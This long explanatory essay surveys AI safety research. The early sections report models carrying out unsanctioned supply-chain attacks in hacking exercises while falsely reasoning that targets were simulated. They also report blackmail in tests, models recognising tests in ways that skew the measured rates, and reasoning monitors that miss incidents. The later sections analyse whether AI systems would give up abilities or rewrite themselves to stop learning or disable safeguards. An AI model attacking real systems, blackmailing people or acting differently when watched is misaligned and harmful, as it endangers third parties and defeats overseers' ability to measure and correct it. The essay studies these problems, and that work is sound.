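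Järviniemi and colleagues show that a model's answer about an act can be a poor guide to whether it will carry out the act in the middle of a long task. This makes GPT-4o's assurance to Thorstad that it would not give people tumors to find a cure for cancer look less reliable. They found the same gap between answers and actions in five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. The gap depended partly on the wording of the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, without mentioning harm, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

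The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how common such attacks were. They ran each exercise several times on eight models and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
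| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but mainly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have gone through with it. The rates for OpenAI's models do rise with each newer model, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported. But the figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs reached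 the text length limit before finishing.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, which in people means reaching the conclusion they want. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it repeatedly gave bad arguments that he was not. One was that his project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date was 2026, though that was the correct date. None of the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that he was real. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well. The researchers suggest that training may have favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

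Anthropic had found something similar in September, when it assessed four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public library while writing that its surroundings were simulated. When the company showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. This suggests that the task itself distorted how the model interpreted the evidence. However, Anthropic's review of its training does not fully support AISI's suggestion about the cause. The company found biased reasoning in some training records, but the rate didn't increase as training went on, and it couldn't identify a single root cause.

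Another model in the September assessment, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. Unclear instructions therefore explain a good deal of Opus 4.7's behavior but much less of Mythos 5's, since Mythos 5 persisted despite clarifications that would have been enough for almost any human contractor.

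Instrumental reasoning best explains what Mythos 5 did. Its actions were steps toward the protected data, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the incidents it examined in September. Imitation may have made those steps easier to take, because a model will have learned from many descriptions of hacking exercises, which are usually simulations. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by adding an easy, legitimate route to the data partway through a run. A model reasoning toward its goal should switch to that route, while one imitating a hacker might continue the attack.

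There is no sign that making the maintainer suffer was a goal of Mythos 5. It treated him as a way into a computer system and would have had no reason to bother him if it had already had access. That makes it more like the paperclip maximizer than like HAL. But the maximizer's indifference was an assumption in a thought experiment. Mythos 5 could state, when asked, that a real person would be harmed, yet this knowledge did not guide its actions.

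### Training the behavior away

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes attempts to remove this kind of misconduct through training. The obvious method is to reward the model for behaving well in scenarios like the blackmail test. This improved older Claude models' scores on the test but not their results in separate audits. The models had apparently learned little beyond how to act in that type of scenario.

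Less direct methods worked better. The researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, so that the model itself was never under threat. Its misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Chin reports that such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test.

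The stories' success is also evidence about why models blackmail people. If models did so only because they had calculated that it would work, reading about well-behaved machines should have made little difference, since the stories don't change what blackmail achieves. The stories did help, which suggests that a model's conduct depends partly on the characters it has learned to play, as it did in Betley and colleagues' experiments. However, the stories may also have taught the models to give honesty more weight, in which case they might still reason instrumentally but reach a better answer. Researchers could test these explanations by raising the stakes. A model that weighs honesty against its goal should become dishonest once the stakes are high enough, while a model whose character has changed might keep behaving well, or might misbehave in unfamiliar scenes whatever the stakes.

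A rate of 19% is still high for an agent that works all day. If it met ten such situations and its choices were independent, the chance that it would attempt blackmail at least once would be 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. Chin also points out that after the blackmail rate fell, Anthropic's researchers described four further problems in tests of agents working alone, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. He infers that the underlying motive remains and now leads to other kinds of misconduct. He may be right, but each problem could also have a different cause, and a common motive would need separate evidence.

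Newer models have improved in tests. Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of AISI's simulated exercises, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%. The drop was smaller in Anthropic's reconstruction of its September case, which was designed to provoke the behavior. There the rate fell from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 to roughly 30% for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic also found that adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test not included in the training.

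The newer models are also better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in 2% of AISI's simulated runs, and the later Anthropic models did so far more often. This could distort the measured rates of bad behavior. Suppose a model behaves as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail study, attempting blackmail 55% of the time when it takes a situation to be real and 6.5% of the time when it takes it for a test. If it recognizes half of all tests, researchers will measure a rate of about 31%. If a successor with the same tendencies recognizes every test, they will measure 6.5%, even though it would still attempt blackmail 55% of the time in situations it took to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute all of the improvement to better training.

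Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one way around this, but motivated reasoning makes it less effective. Anthropic found that an automated monitor reading the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident the company assessed in September, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behavior.

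## The argument that a capable system might give up general ability

The models in these experiments kept all their abilities and sometimes used them in ways nobody wanted. The second claim about advanced AI is that a capable system might deliberately make itself less capable, because a simpler system would do its task better. The case for this is still mostly theoretical.

### What counts as capability reduction

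Capability reduction is a system's choice to lose abilities it has. An AI assistant that can translate Finnish reduces its capability if it deletes whatever lets it do this, so that it couldn't translate Finnish even if its goal required it. If it deliberately mistranslates during a test, it is only hiding the ability, and if nobody ever sends it any Finnish, the ability is only unused. An assistant that turns down a chance to learn Estonian loses nothing it had. Removal by developers doesn't count because the system didn't choose it, and neither does an accidental loss, even one caused by the system's own actions.

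The argument here concerns systems that would give up abilities as a means to an ordinary goal, such as winning at chess.

### The sea squirt and the chess computer

Bostrom lists cognitive enhancement as a convergent instrumental goal, but he allows that an agent may sometimes want the opposite. Intelligence and knowledge take time and effort to acquire, and they use memory and processing power. If they require enough of these resources, an agent "might prefer less knowledge and less intelligence". An agent that can get reliable expert advice may also have little need for its own intelligence. The resource requirements matter because, in idealized models of decision-making, information that takes no resources to acquire or use never makes an agent worse off, since the agent can always ignore it.

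Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, a small marine animal. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis* reports that the central nervous system of one species' larva has fewer than 100 neurons and about 250 supporting cells. The adult has a brain too. According to *The nervous system of the adult ascidian Ciona intestinalis Type A*, the animal rebuilds its central nervous system to control functions such as feeding, digestion and reproduction. *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate* explains that some adult structures grow from cells the larva had set aside.

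The sea squirt replaces one specialized nervous system with another. It doesn't weigh whether to do so, because the change evolved through natural selection. The example shows that an animal can benefit from breaking down tissue that uses a lot of energy once its surroundings no longer require it, but it doesn't show that an intelligent agent would decide to do the same.

A thought experiment from an online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay *Qualitatively Confused* comes closer to the claim. A reader imagined that IBM's engineers had built Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a general AI that placed a high value on winning chess matches. It could rewrite its own software, but it couldn't add hardware or manipulate people into adding it. Its general intelligence would take up computing power that it could otherwise use to search for good moves. The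 reader suggested that the system might notice this and knowingly give up its general intelligence, rewriting itself from scratch as a program that could only play chess, because that program would win more often.

Omohundro expected his chess robot to seize more resources instead. The predictions differ because Omohundro's robot can use its general ability to get more computing power from the outside world, while the imagined Deep Blue can only rearrange what it already has. The reader thought that even a system able to rebuild its hardware might prefer to give up general ability if time was short, since rewriting software could be easier and less risky than acquiring computers.

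### The argument step by step

The reasoning behind the Deep Blue example has these steps:

1. The system judges any change to itself by its present goal.
2. Its computing power, memory or time is limited, and it can't easily get more.
3. Its general ability uses some of these resources, which would serve the goal better if the system devoted them to its task.
4. The task won't change in a way that requires the lost ability.
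5. The system can accurately predict how it would perform after the change.
6. No other plan would bring the same benefit at a lower cost.
7. Therefore a system that chooses whatever serves its goal best will give up the general ability.

The conclusion depends on the sixth premise, which is unstated in the thought experiment. Several of the main objections just describe a better plan.

### Judging changes by the present goal

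A system that can rewrite itself could also rewrite its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical general AI that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that changes its goal so that every outcome counts as perfect. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates future outcomes.

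A "hedonistic" agent scores future events by whatever goal it will have at the time. An "ignorant" agent uses its present goal but assumes that it will keep choosing as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A "realistic" agent uses its present goal and accounts for how modifying itself would affect its later choices.

Suppose the agent has ten games left and would win six of them. If it changed its goal, it would stop trying and win none. If it became a pure chess program, it would win eight. The three agents would score these options as follows:

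| Agent | Leave itself alone | Make every game count as a win | Become a pure chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. In the paper's main version, it also fails to foresee that a rewrite would affect its play, so the last option scores only 6. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, so it might damage itself for no reason. Only the realistic agent has a reason to choose the rewrite that wins more games. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences of doing so and judges them by its current goal. The argument for capability reduction therefore works only for a realistic agent.

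However, the last column of the table goes beyond their model. Their realistic agent chooses perfectly from the start and can think without using any time or resources, so rewriting itself could not improve its play. It also gives every possible observation some probability, so it never adopts a version of itself that would respond badly to one of them. It can lose only the skills for situations that its own choices rule out. If it always opens with the king's pawn when playing White, it may forget how to continue from a queen's pawn opening, but it must remember how to answer every reply its opponent could make, however strange.

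Whether the agent would forget even the queen's pawn opening depends on how it chooses between equally good options. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves an earlier version of the result for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain. Such an agent would keep a useless skill if keeping it had no downside. Everitt and colleagues let their agent choose either option in a tie, so it might drop the skill. In both models, the agent has no reason to give up an ability unless keeping it has a downside.

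Some abilities do hinder a system's present goal. Engineers often make a learning system occasionally try random actions to discover whether its picture of the world is wrong. These actions typically lower the score the system expects, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop taking them. A system designed to change its goal as it learns more about what people want may also rewrite itself to stop learning. In both cases the system would be serving its present goal, but people would lose a way of correcting its mistakes.

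The Gödel machine is a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that contains axioms about its hardware, its own code and its goal, along with a component that searches for proofs. The program can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful and that it would be no better to keep looking for a different one. *2006* (2007), a survey of AI's history and prospects, points out that this guarantee covers "even those rewrites that destroy the proof searcher".

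A Gödel machine could therefore prove that it would do better without further self-improvement, delete its proof searcher and use the freed resources for its task. This makes the Deep Blue story logically coherent, but it doesn't make such rewrites likely. The machine would first have to find the proof, which would be only as reliable as the axioms about the machine and its surroundings.

### Scarce resources and costly generality

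In the thought experiment, Deep Blue can't get more hardware. A real system might be able to rent another computer, and it would do so if it valued its general ability more than the rent. Scarcity is more plausible for a space probe far from Earth, a medical implant with a small battery, or a trading program that has to respond within microseconds, because more resources would either be unavailable or arrive too late.

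Even when resources are scarce, general ability doesn't always use many of them. An unused program on a disk takes up storage but no processor time. But a large language model may run the same huge network to choose a chess move as to write a poem, and a small network trained only on chess would need much less computation. General ability can also help with a narrow task. A chess player that can read could study an opponent's interviews for signs of which openings he has been practicing. Whether the savings from giving up general ability outweigh such losses depends on the task.

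Greater generality can require more data as well as more computing. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) describe a learner that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes with a formula, which it can make more flexible by adding terms. With ten terms, the formula can fit any labels on ten different examples, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the learner has found a real pattern. A learner that adds terms whenever this improves its score on the data at hand may end up unable to learn something it could have learned before. Wang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a self-modifying system is guaranteed to remain able to learn if and only if there is a fixed limit on how flexible it can become.

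A system with little data may therefore do better with a simpler method. This is a reason to use the simple method for one task, not to delete the flexible method, which might suit another task with more data. Wang and colleagues also warn that a system that moves to a weaker machine with finite memory may no longer be able to learn things it could learn before.

### Building a tool or storing a copy

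The general AI could benefit from a chess program without becoming one. It could write the program and run it as a tool. If the two had separate computers, the AI would lose nothing. On Deep Blue's single machine they would compete for processing power, so the AI would have to stop running during games. It could still leave itself on the disk and restart after the match. It would then keep its general ability and play just as well as if it had erased itself.

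The most serious problem for the argument is that, even if nearly everything else in it is right, it doesn't give the system a reason to lose general ability permanently. If that ability wastes processing power during a game, the system has a reason to switch it off until the game ends. It would have a reason to erase the ability only if keeping a copy had some further disadvantage.

One reason to give up an ability would be to save storage. Bostrom makes a similar point about goals, that an agent may discard part of its goal if storing or processing that part takes too many resources relative to the chance that it will ever matter. The same reasoning applies to abilities, and it might matter for a tiny device whose memory is nearly full, but a system in an ordinary data center could keep a copy at trivial expense. Bostrom also suggests that advanced software agents might be able to download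 skills. Deleting an ability would then be safer but less significant, because the agent could quickly get it back.

A copy is useful only if something restarts it at the right time. A timer could do this when the match ended, but a pure chess program wouldn't recognize that the organizers had changed the rules or that the building was on fire. The system could set up triggers for problems it foresaw. To respond to problems it hadn't foreseen, it would have to leave something running that could understand them, which would require some of the general ability it was trying to do without. Without that, and unless someone else restarted the copy, the system couldn't use its general ability in the unexpected situations where it would be needed most.

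### Tasks that change and results that need protection

Chess suits the argument unusually well because its rules hardly ever change. Most work is less predictable, and recent experiments illustrate how specialization can become a disadvantage when the work changes. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that adapt by rewriting their own prompts, memory or control code while the underlying language model stays the same. They gave the agents one kind of task after another without telling them when the kind changed.

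One method, called GEPA, rewrites a section of the agent's prompt based on its successes and failures. The agent first practiced on requests in which users had left out necessary details, so it had to ask for them. Its accuracy on such requests rose from about 54% to 69%. It then practiced with the same software tools on requests that included every necessary detail, where unnecessary questions counted against it, and its accuracy on the first kind fell back to about 56%. In another test, the agent practiced answering questions about a motor-racing database and then practiced on two other databases. Afterward, it was about two percentage points worse on the racing questions than before any practice.

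The agents didn't choose these losses, and nobody had told them to protect their earlier skills, so this isn't capability reduction. All three methods that Chen and colleagues tested also improved average performance across the four sequences of tasks. But the results are a reason not to assume that a task is stable just because it looks much the same from day to day. They also show why a stored copy is useful, since the underlying model never changed and anyone who had saved the earlier prompt could have restored the lost skill.

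A system may need general ability even if its task never changes, because it may have to protect its work. A program that can only play chess can't stop anyone from unplugging it or tampering with its code. Bostrom argues that an agent would value becoming more intelligent very highly if its goals were fairly unbounded and it were in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent would give up its best chance of shaping the future if it narrowed itself.

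The need for protection is much weaker when the goal has an end. If the imagined Deep Blue cares only about one match against Kasparov, it has nothing left to protect once the match is over. Until then, it could rely on IBM's engineers to keep the power on, since they also want it to win. A system that expects its operators to switch it off or give it a different goal can't leave its protection to them. The argument therefore applies best to systems with limited goals and good reason to trust the people around them, which are also the systems people have least reason to fear. It gives little reassurance about an ambitious system in conflict with its operators.

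### Knowing what would be lost

A system that misunderstands a change to itself might destroy its abilities by mistake. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that needs far more computing power than any real machine could have. At each step, AIXI calculates which action would bring the most reward, assuming that it will keep choosing the best action at every later step. It has no model of itself as a physical object that can break. Fox's *Anvil Problem* cites a comment Yudkowsky posted on March 15, 2008, in which he argued that AIXI would sooner or later drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, because it couldn't conceive of an outside event changing its own computations.

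The Deep Blue thought experiment was a reply to this comment, meant as a contrast. A crushed AIXI and a pure chess program have both lost general intelligence, but only the chess program's predecessor predicted the loss and chose it. AIXI is closer to Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, which doesn't account for how changes to itself will affect its later actions.

It isn't clear how much the anvil problem would affect real systems. A practical approximation of AIXI might learn from experience that its reward depends on a particular piece of hardware, and then protect that hardware. Fox also mentions an argument that carefully redefining how AIXI behaves when it departs from its usual policy may solve the problem in practice.

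In one respect, a system should find it easier to predict the effects of losing ability than of gaining it. It can't work out exactly what a much more intelligent version of itself would do, because it would then already be that intelligent. But a general AI can write a chess program and test it in thousands of games before deciding whether to become it. The value of the abilities it would lose is harder to test, since that depends on situations that haven't arisen yet. Becoming the narrow program could therefore be a mistake even if the system correctly predicted how well it would play.

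Small errors of judgment can also build up. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, extend Everitt and colleagues' model to agents that are not perfectly rational. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 unit of value per step and has a discount rate of 0.9, so that the most it can look forward to is 10 units. At each step it picks an option that is within 0.01 of the best. In the worst case, the loss from self-modification by step t is

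0.01 ÷ 0.9^(t − 1), up to a maximum of 10

The loss is about 0.08 at step 21 but reaches the full 10 at step 67. It can grow this large because the agent discounts the future. A rewrite that will destroy 1 unit of value 50 steps from now counts as a loss of only about 0.005 today, so the agent may accept it as a negligible mistake. By contrast, an agent that always makes the best choice given slightly inaccurate beliefs about its environment may lose some value, but the loss doesn't grow over time.

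These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would do so badly. They also assume that the agent can keep modifying itself without limit. The imagined Deep Blue would modify itself only once, because it would then be a pure chess program that can't rewrite its own code. Its mistakes couldn't accumulate over many rewrites, but if that single rewrite was a mistake, the program could never undo it.

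## How to weigh capability against its cost for a task

Before giving up its general ability, the imagined Deep Blue would have to compare the chess strength it would gain with everything it would lose. Economists and computer scientists have worked out rules for such comparisons, mostly to help people design machines. The same rules apply to a machine that redesigns itself, if it can estimate the quantities involved.

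### The resource balance principle

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, considers two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. Each runs faster with more memory, partly because it can store results it would otherwise have to recompute, but each extra megabyte helps less than the one before. The best division is the one where a little more memory would speed up either program by the same amount. At any other division, moving some memory from one program to the other would save time overall.

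Suppose the first program takes 9 ÷ x seconds with x megabytes, the second takes 1 ÷ y seconds with y megabytes, and they share 8 megabytes. With 4 megabytes each, they take 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 seconds in total. With 6 for the first and 2 for the second, they take 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 seconds. No other division is faster, because at that point extra memory would save time at the same rate in both programs, a quarter of a second per megabyte.

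Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and applies it to almost anything that has parts. If an animal would gain more from larger lungs than from a larger heart, it would do better with slightly larger lungs and a slightly smaller heart. The Self-Aware Systems post about the chess robot extends the principle to sense organs, memories and the effort a system puts into proving theorems.

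In the Deep Blue story, general reasoning and chess search compete for the same processor. Under the principle, the system should move computing power from reasoning to search for as long as search gains more from it. But the less of an ability remains, the more the system usually loses with each further cut. In the memory example, a program left with almost no memory would take almost forever, so the best division never reduces either program to nothing. If general reasoning can be reduced gradually, the system would remove it completely only if even the first small amount of it was worth less than the last small amount of search. The system might also remove it if it can't be reduced gradually, for example because a language model below a certain size couldn't do the job at all.

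In the same talk, Omohundro argued that any sufficiently powerful AI will try to improve itself, because an improvement makes every later action more effective. This conflicts with the Deep Blue story only if an improvement has to make a system more general. If an improvement is whatever serves the system's goal better, turning into a pure chess program could qualify.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, argues that extra intelligence may not be worth the computing power it requires. A rational agent might then do better to buy more efficient sensors or to pursue its goal with the intelligence it has. The essay also claims that generality makes a system less efficient at each task, but it gives no measurements. One commenter replied that software and hardware had so far improved quickly and that any limit seemed far off.

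### When further thinking is worthwhile

A system also has to decide how long to think before it acts. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, use a formula for this that dates from 1991. In words, it is

value of a computation = expected value of the best action after the computation − value of the best action now − cost of the computation

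Suppose a chess program is choosing between two moves. Move A wins with probability 0.6. Move B wins with probability 0.8 or 0.2. The program assigns these equal odds, but a deeper search would show which is right. Without the search, the program plays A and wins with probability 0.6. With the search, it plays B in the half of cases where B wins with probability 0.8, and A otherwise, so it wins with probability 0.7 on average. The search therefore adds 0.1 to the probability of winning, before accounting for the time it takes. If using that time lowers the probability by 0.04, the net gain is 0.06.

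If the only possibilities for B were 0.55 and 0.45, the program would play A regardless of the search result. The search would then have a value of −0.04, no matter how much the program learned from it.

According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), an agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value. But choosing computations also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that finding the perfect sequence of computations is intractable, and that a good reasoner will often reach the same solution with less computing if it doesn't look for that sequence. Practical systems use shortcuts, such as considering only the immediate benefit of the next computation. Omohundro saw no danger of an endless regress, because at some point acting has a higher expected value than thinking about how to act.

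This rule determines when a system should leave an ability unused. A program that stops searching after ten seconds can still search for an hour on its next move. Deciding whether to have the ability at all means choosing between a program that has it and one that doesn't.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, provide a standard for comparing whole programs. They start from a problem with perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the best action at every moment. A chess program could in principle find the best move by searching every possible line of play to its end. But the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would run out of time before it moved.

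They therefore judge programs by how well they do on a real machine. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program l that has the highest value of

V(l, M, E)

among all the programs that machine M can run. V is the program's expected score, and E is the set of environments it may face, with a probability for each. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, though the number is 2 multiplied by itself about 67 million times. At least one of these programs must have the best expected results in tournament chess, even if nobody knows which.

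The best program depends on the goal, the machine and the environments the machine will face. If a small machine will face only chess problems, its best program probably only plays chess. If it will sometimes face other problems, the best program may include some general ability. A larger machine may have room for both specialized chess skill and general ability.

Russell and Subramanian prove results for some simple cases, using the example of a machine that sorts letters by address. Suppose a quick method takes 1 second per letter and is right 90% of the time, while a slow method takes 3 seconds and is right 95% of the time. If the next letter always arrives after 2 seconds, the best program uses only the quick method, but if it arrives after 4 seconds, the best program uses only the slow one. If there is no deadline but each second carries a penalty, the best program uses the method with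 the highest accuracy after subtracting its time penalty. At 0.04 per second, the quick method is better, with a value of 0.86 against 0.83. At 0.01 per second, the slow method is better, with 0.92 against 0.89.

In each of these cases the machine needs only one method, but when the deadline is uncertain it can do better with two. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the machine must then act on the best answer it has. The quick method alone scores 0.81 and the slow one about 0.67. Running the quick method first and then the slow one scores 0.84, because the machine usually has an answer ready and often has time for a better one. Uncertainty about the task is therefore a reason to keep several methods, even on a machine with limited time.

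In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the designer uses the score to choose a program, and the best program doesn't need any information about the alternatives. A system choosing its own program would have to search for a better one while still doing its job, and the search would use some of the computing power that the change was meant to save.

### A chess calculation

Some assumed numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose the imagined Deep Blue uses seven eighths of its hardware for general reasoning and one eighth for chess search. It is as strong as its opponent, so its expected score per game is 0.50, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. If it drops general reasoning, its search gets eight times the computing power, which is three doublings. Suppose each doubling adds 50 points to its chess rating. The standard rating formula gives a player who is D points stronger an expected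 score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

With D = 150, this is about 0.70.

But the organizers might replace chess with a game that the specialist can't play. The specialist would then score 0, while the general system would still score 0.50. If the probability of this change is p, dropping general reasoning gives an expected score of 0.70 × (1 − p), which is better than 0.50 only if p is below 2/7, or about 29%.

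Now suppose the system can restore its general reasoning from a stored copy, and that the delay lowers its score by 0.05. If the game changes, it scores 0.45 instead of 0. Its expected score is 0.70 × (1 − p) + 0.45 × p, which is above 0.50 whenever p is below 0.8.

In both cases, dropping the ability pays if

p < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

The gain is what the system adds to its score if the task stays the same, here 0.20. The loss is how much worse it does than the general system if the task changes, which is 0.50 without a copy and 0.05 with one. Different assumptions about the benefit of extra search give these results:

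| Benefit of extra search | Score at chess after the change | Dropping pays without a copy if p is below | Dropping pays with a copy if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points per doubling | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 50 points per doubling | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 100 points per doubling | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Wins every game | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Whether a system can reverse specializing matters more than how much stronger the specialist is. If the task is more likely than not to change, specializing irreversibly would not be worth it, even if the specialist won every game. A much weaker specialist would be worth it if the system could switch back.

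A copy also protects the system if it misjudges the odds. Suppose it estimates p at 25% when the true figure is 35%, and drops its general reasoning. Its expected score is about 0.61 with a copy but about 0.46 without one, in which case it would have done better to keep its general reasoning.

Small risks add up over a long run of games. Suppose the task has a 1% chance of changing permanently before each game. Without a copy, the specialist has the higher expected total for about the first 70 games. Over 100 games, its expected total is about 44 points, compared with 50 for the general system.

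The calculation assumes that general reasoning doesn't improve the system's chess. If using it to study opponents added 60 rating points, the net benefit of dropping general reasoning would fall from 150 points to 90. An irreversible change would then be worthwhile only if p were below about 20%.

These numbers support only part of the claim that a capable system might give up abilities. Giving them up is easiest to justify when a saved copy could restore them, but then the system has only put them aside. If they can't be restored, giving them up is worthwhile only when the task is unlikely to change.

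### Learning from limited evidence

The chess calculation also assumes that the system knows how well each version of itself would play, when it would usually have to estimate this from limited data. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that keeps any change to itself that helps it pass more of the tests it can see. The agent may be learning to pass those particular tests rather than to write better programs, even though each change looks like an improvement. They call this conflict between scoring well now and staying able to learn the "utility-learning tension".

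Their theorem ties reliable learning to a fixed limit on flexibility. That limit must hold for all the versions a system could turn into, taken together, so limiting each version separately isn't enough. For example, each version might contain just one fixed rule for sorting numbers into two classes, which is as simple as a version can be. But a system that can choose among an unlimited supply of such rules can fit any data, including pure noise.

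Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard with two tests. A change must reduce errors by a set margin on data the system did not train on, and it must keep the system's flexibility within a limit set beforehand to suit the amount of data. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and each measured error rate is accurate to within 1 point. The measured rate must then fall by at least 4 points, because the old and new measurements could each be off by 1. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error rate by at least 2 points, so a system that starts at 30% and can't get below 10% will accept at most ten changes.

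The safeguard fails if the system can rewrite it, and the system may have a reason to rewrite it because the tests will sometimes block changes it prefers. Wang and colleagues say they have not fully solved this problem. For now, a designer would have to choose the limit and protect it.

Their result gives a reason for a system not to become too flexible, but no reason for a system already within the limit to shrink. The guarantee is for the worst case, and they acknowledge that large models often learn well with far more flexibility than such guarantees allow. The guarantee also assumes that the data keep coming from the same source, so it does not cover the changing task in the chess example.

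*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human control. People can correct a system only so many times, and if its flexibility has grown without limit, it may learn to behave well only in the cases they corrected. Limiting its flexibility could therefore be worthwhile for the sake of human control, even if it made the system worse at its task.

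Tětek and colleagues study small mistakes in choosing, which are a different weakness from mistakes in learning. The worst-case loss from repeated self-modification grows more slowly if the agent is patient. An agent whose choices are within 0.01 of the best could lose everything by step 67 with a discount rate of 0.9, or by step 918 with a rate of 0.99. If the allowed error is zero, there is no such loss, which matches what Everitt and colleagues had proved for perfect agents.

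Mistaken knowledge does less damage. Suppose an agent with a discount rate of 0.9 chooses perfectly but misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.01. It loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, however often it modifies itself. If its probabilities for events are off by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65. Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody corrects the agent, and leave open whether an agent that knew its judgment was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself.

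### Longer reasoning can lower accuracy

Today's AI systems provide evidence about a smaller choice, how much ability to use on a task. Many language models write out their reasoning in steps before they answer, and they can write few steps or many. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) identifies tasks on which models become less accurate as their reasoning gets longer. The researchers designed these tasks to reveal the problem, and the models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests.

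One possible cause is that errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, a model avoids such a mistake about 90% of the time over 10 steps, but only about 60% over 50. Extra steps have to help enough to outweigh the added risk. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues that gives this explanation. In that study, accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer, and the best length was shorter for more capable models. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself proposes another cause, a limit on how much a model can attend to.

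Training can stop longer reasoning from reducing accuracy, at least in some models. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes language models that answer questions about sound. Without this training, a model's accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After the researchers rewarded good reasoning, longer reasoning helped, and accuracy reached 76.5%. When they also penalized unnecessary reasoning, accuracy reached 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

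Researchers in these studies compared reasoning of different lengths or trained a model to prefer a certain length. The results show that more computation can make an answer worse, although the Deep Blue story doesn't depend on that. They do not show a model choosing to compute less because it expected to do better.

### Choosing how hard to think

Many companies let users choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at different effort settings on math, science, programming and command-line tasks. The models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they often failed some that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new ones and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

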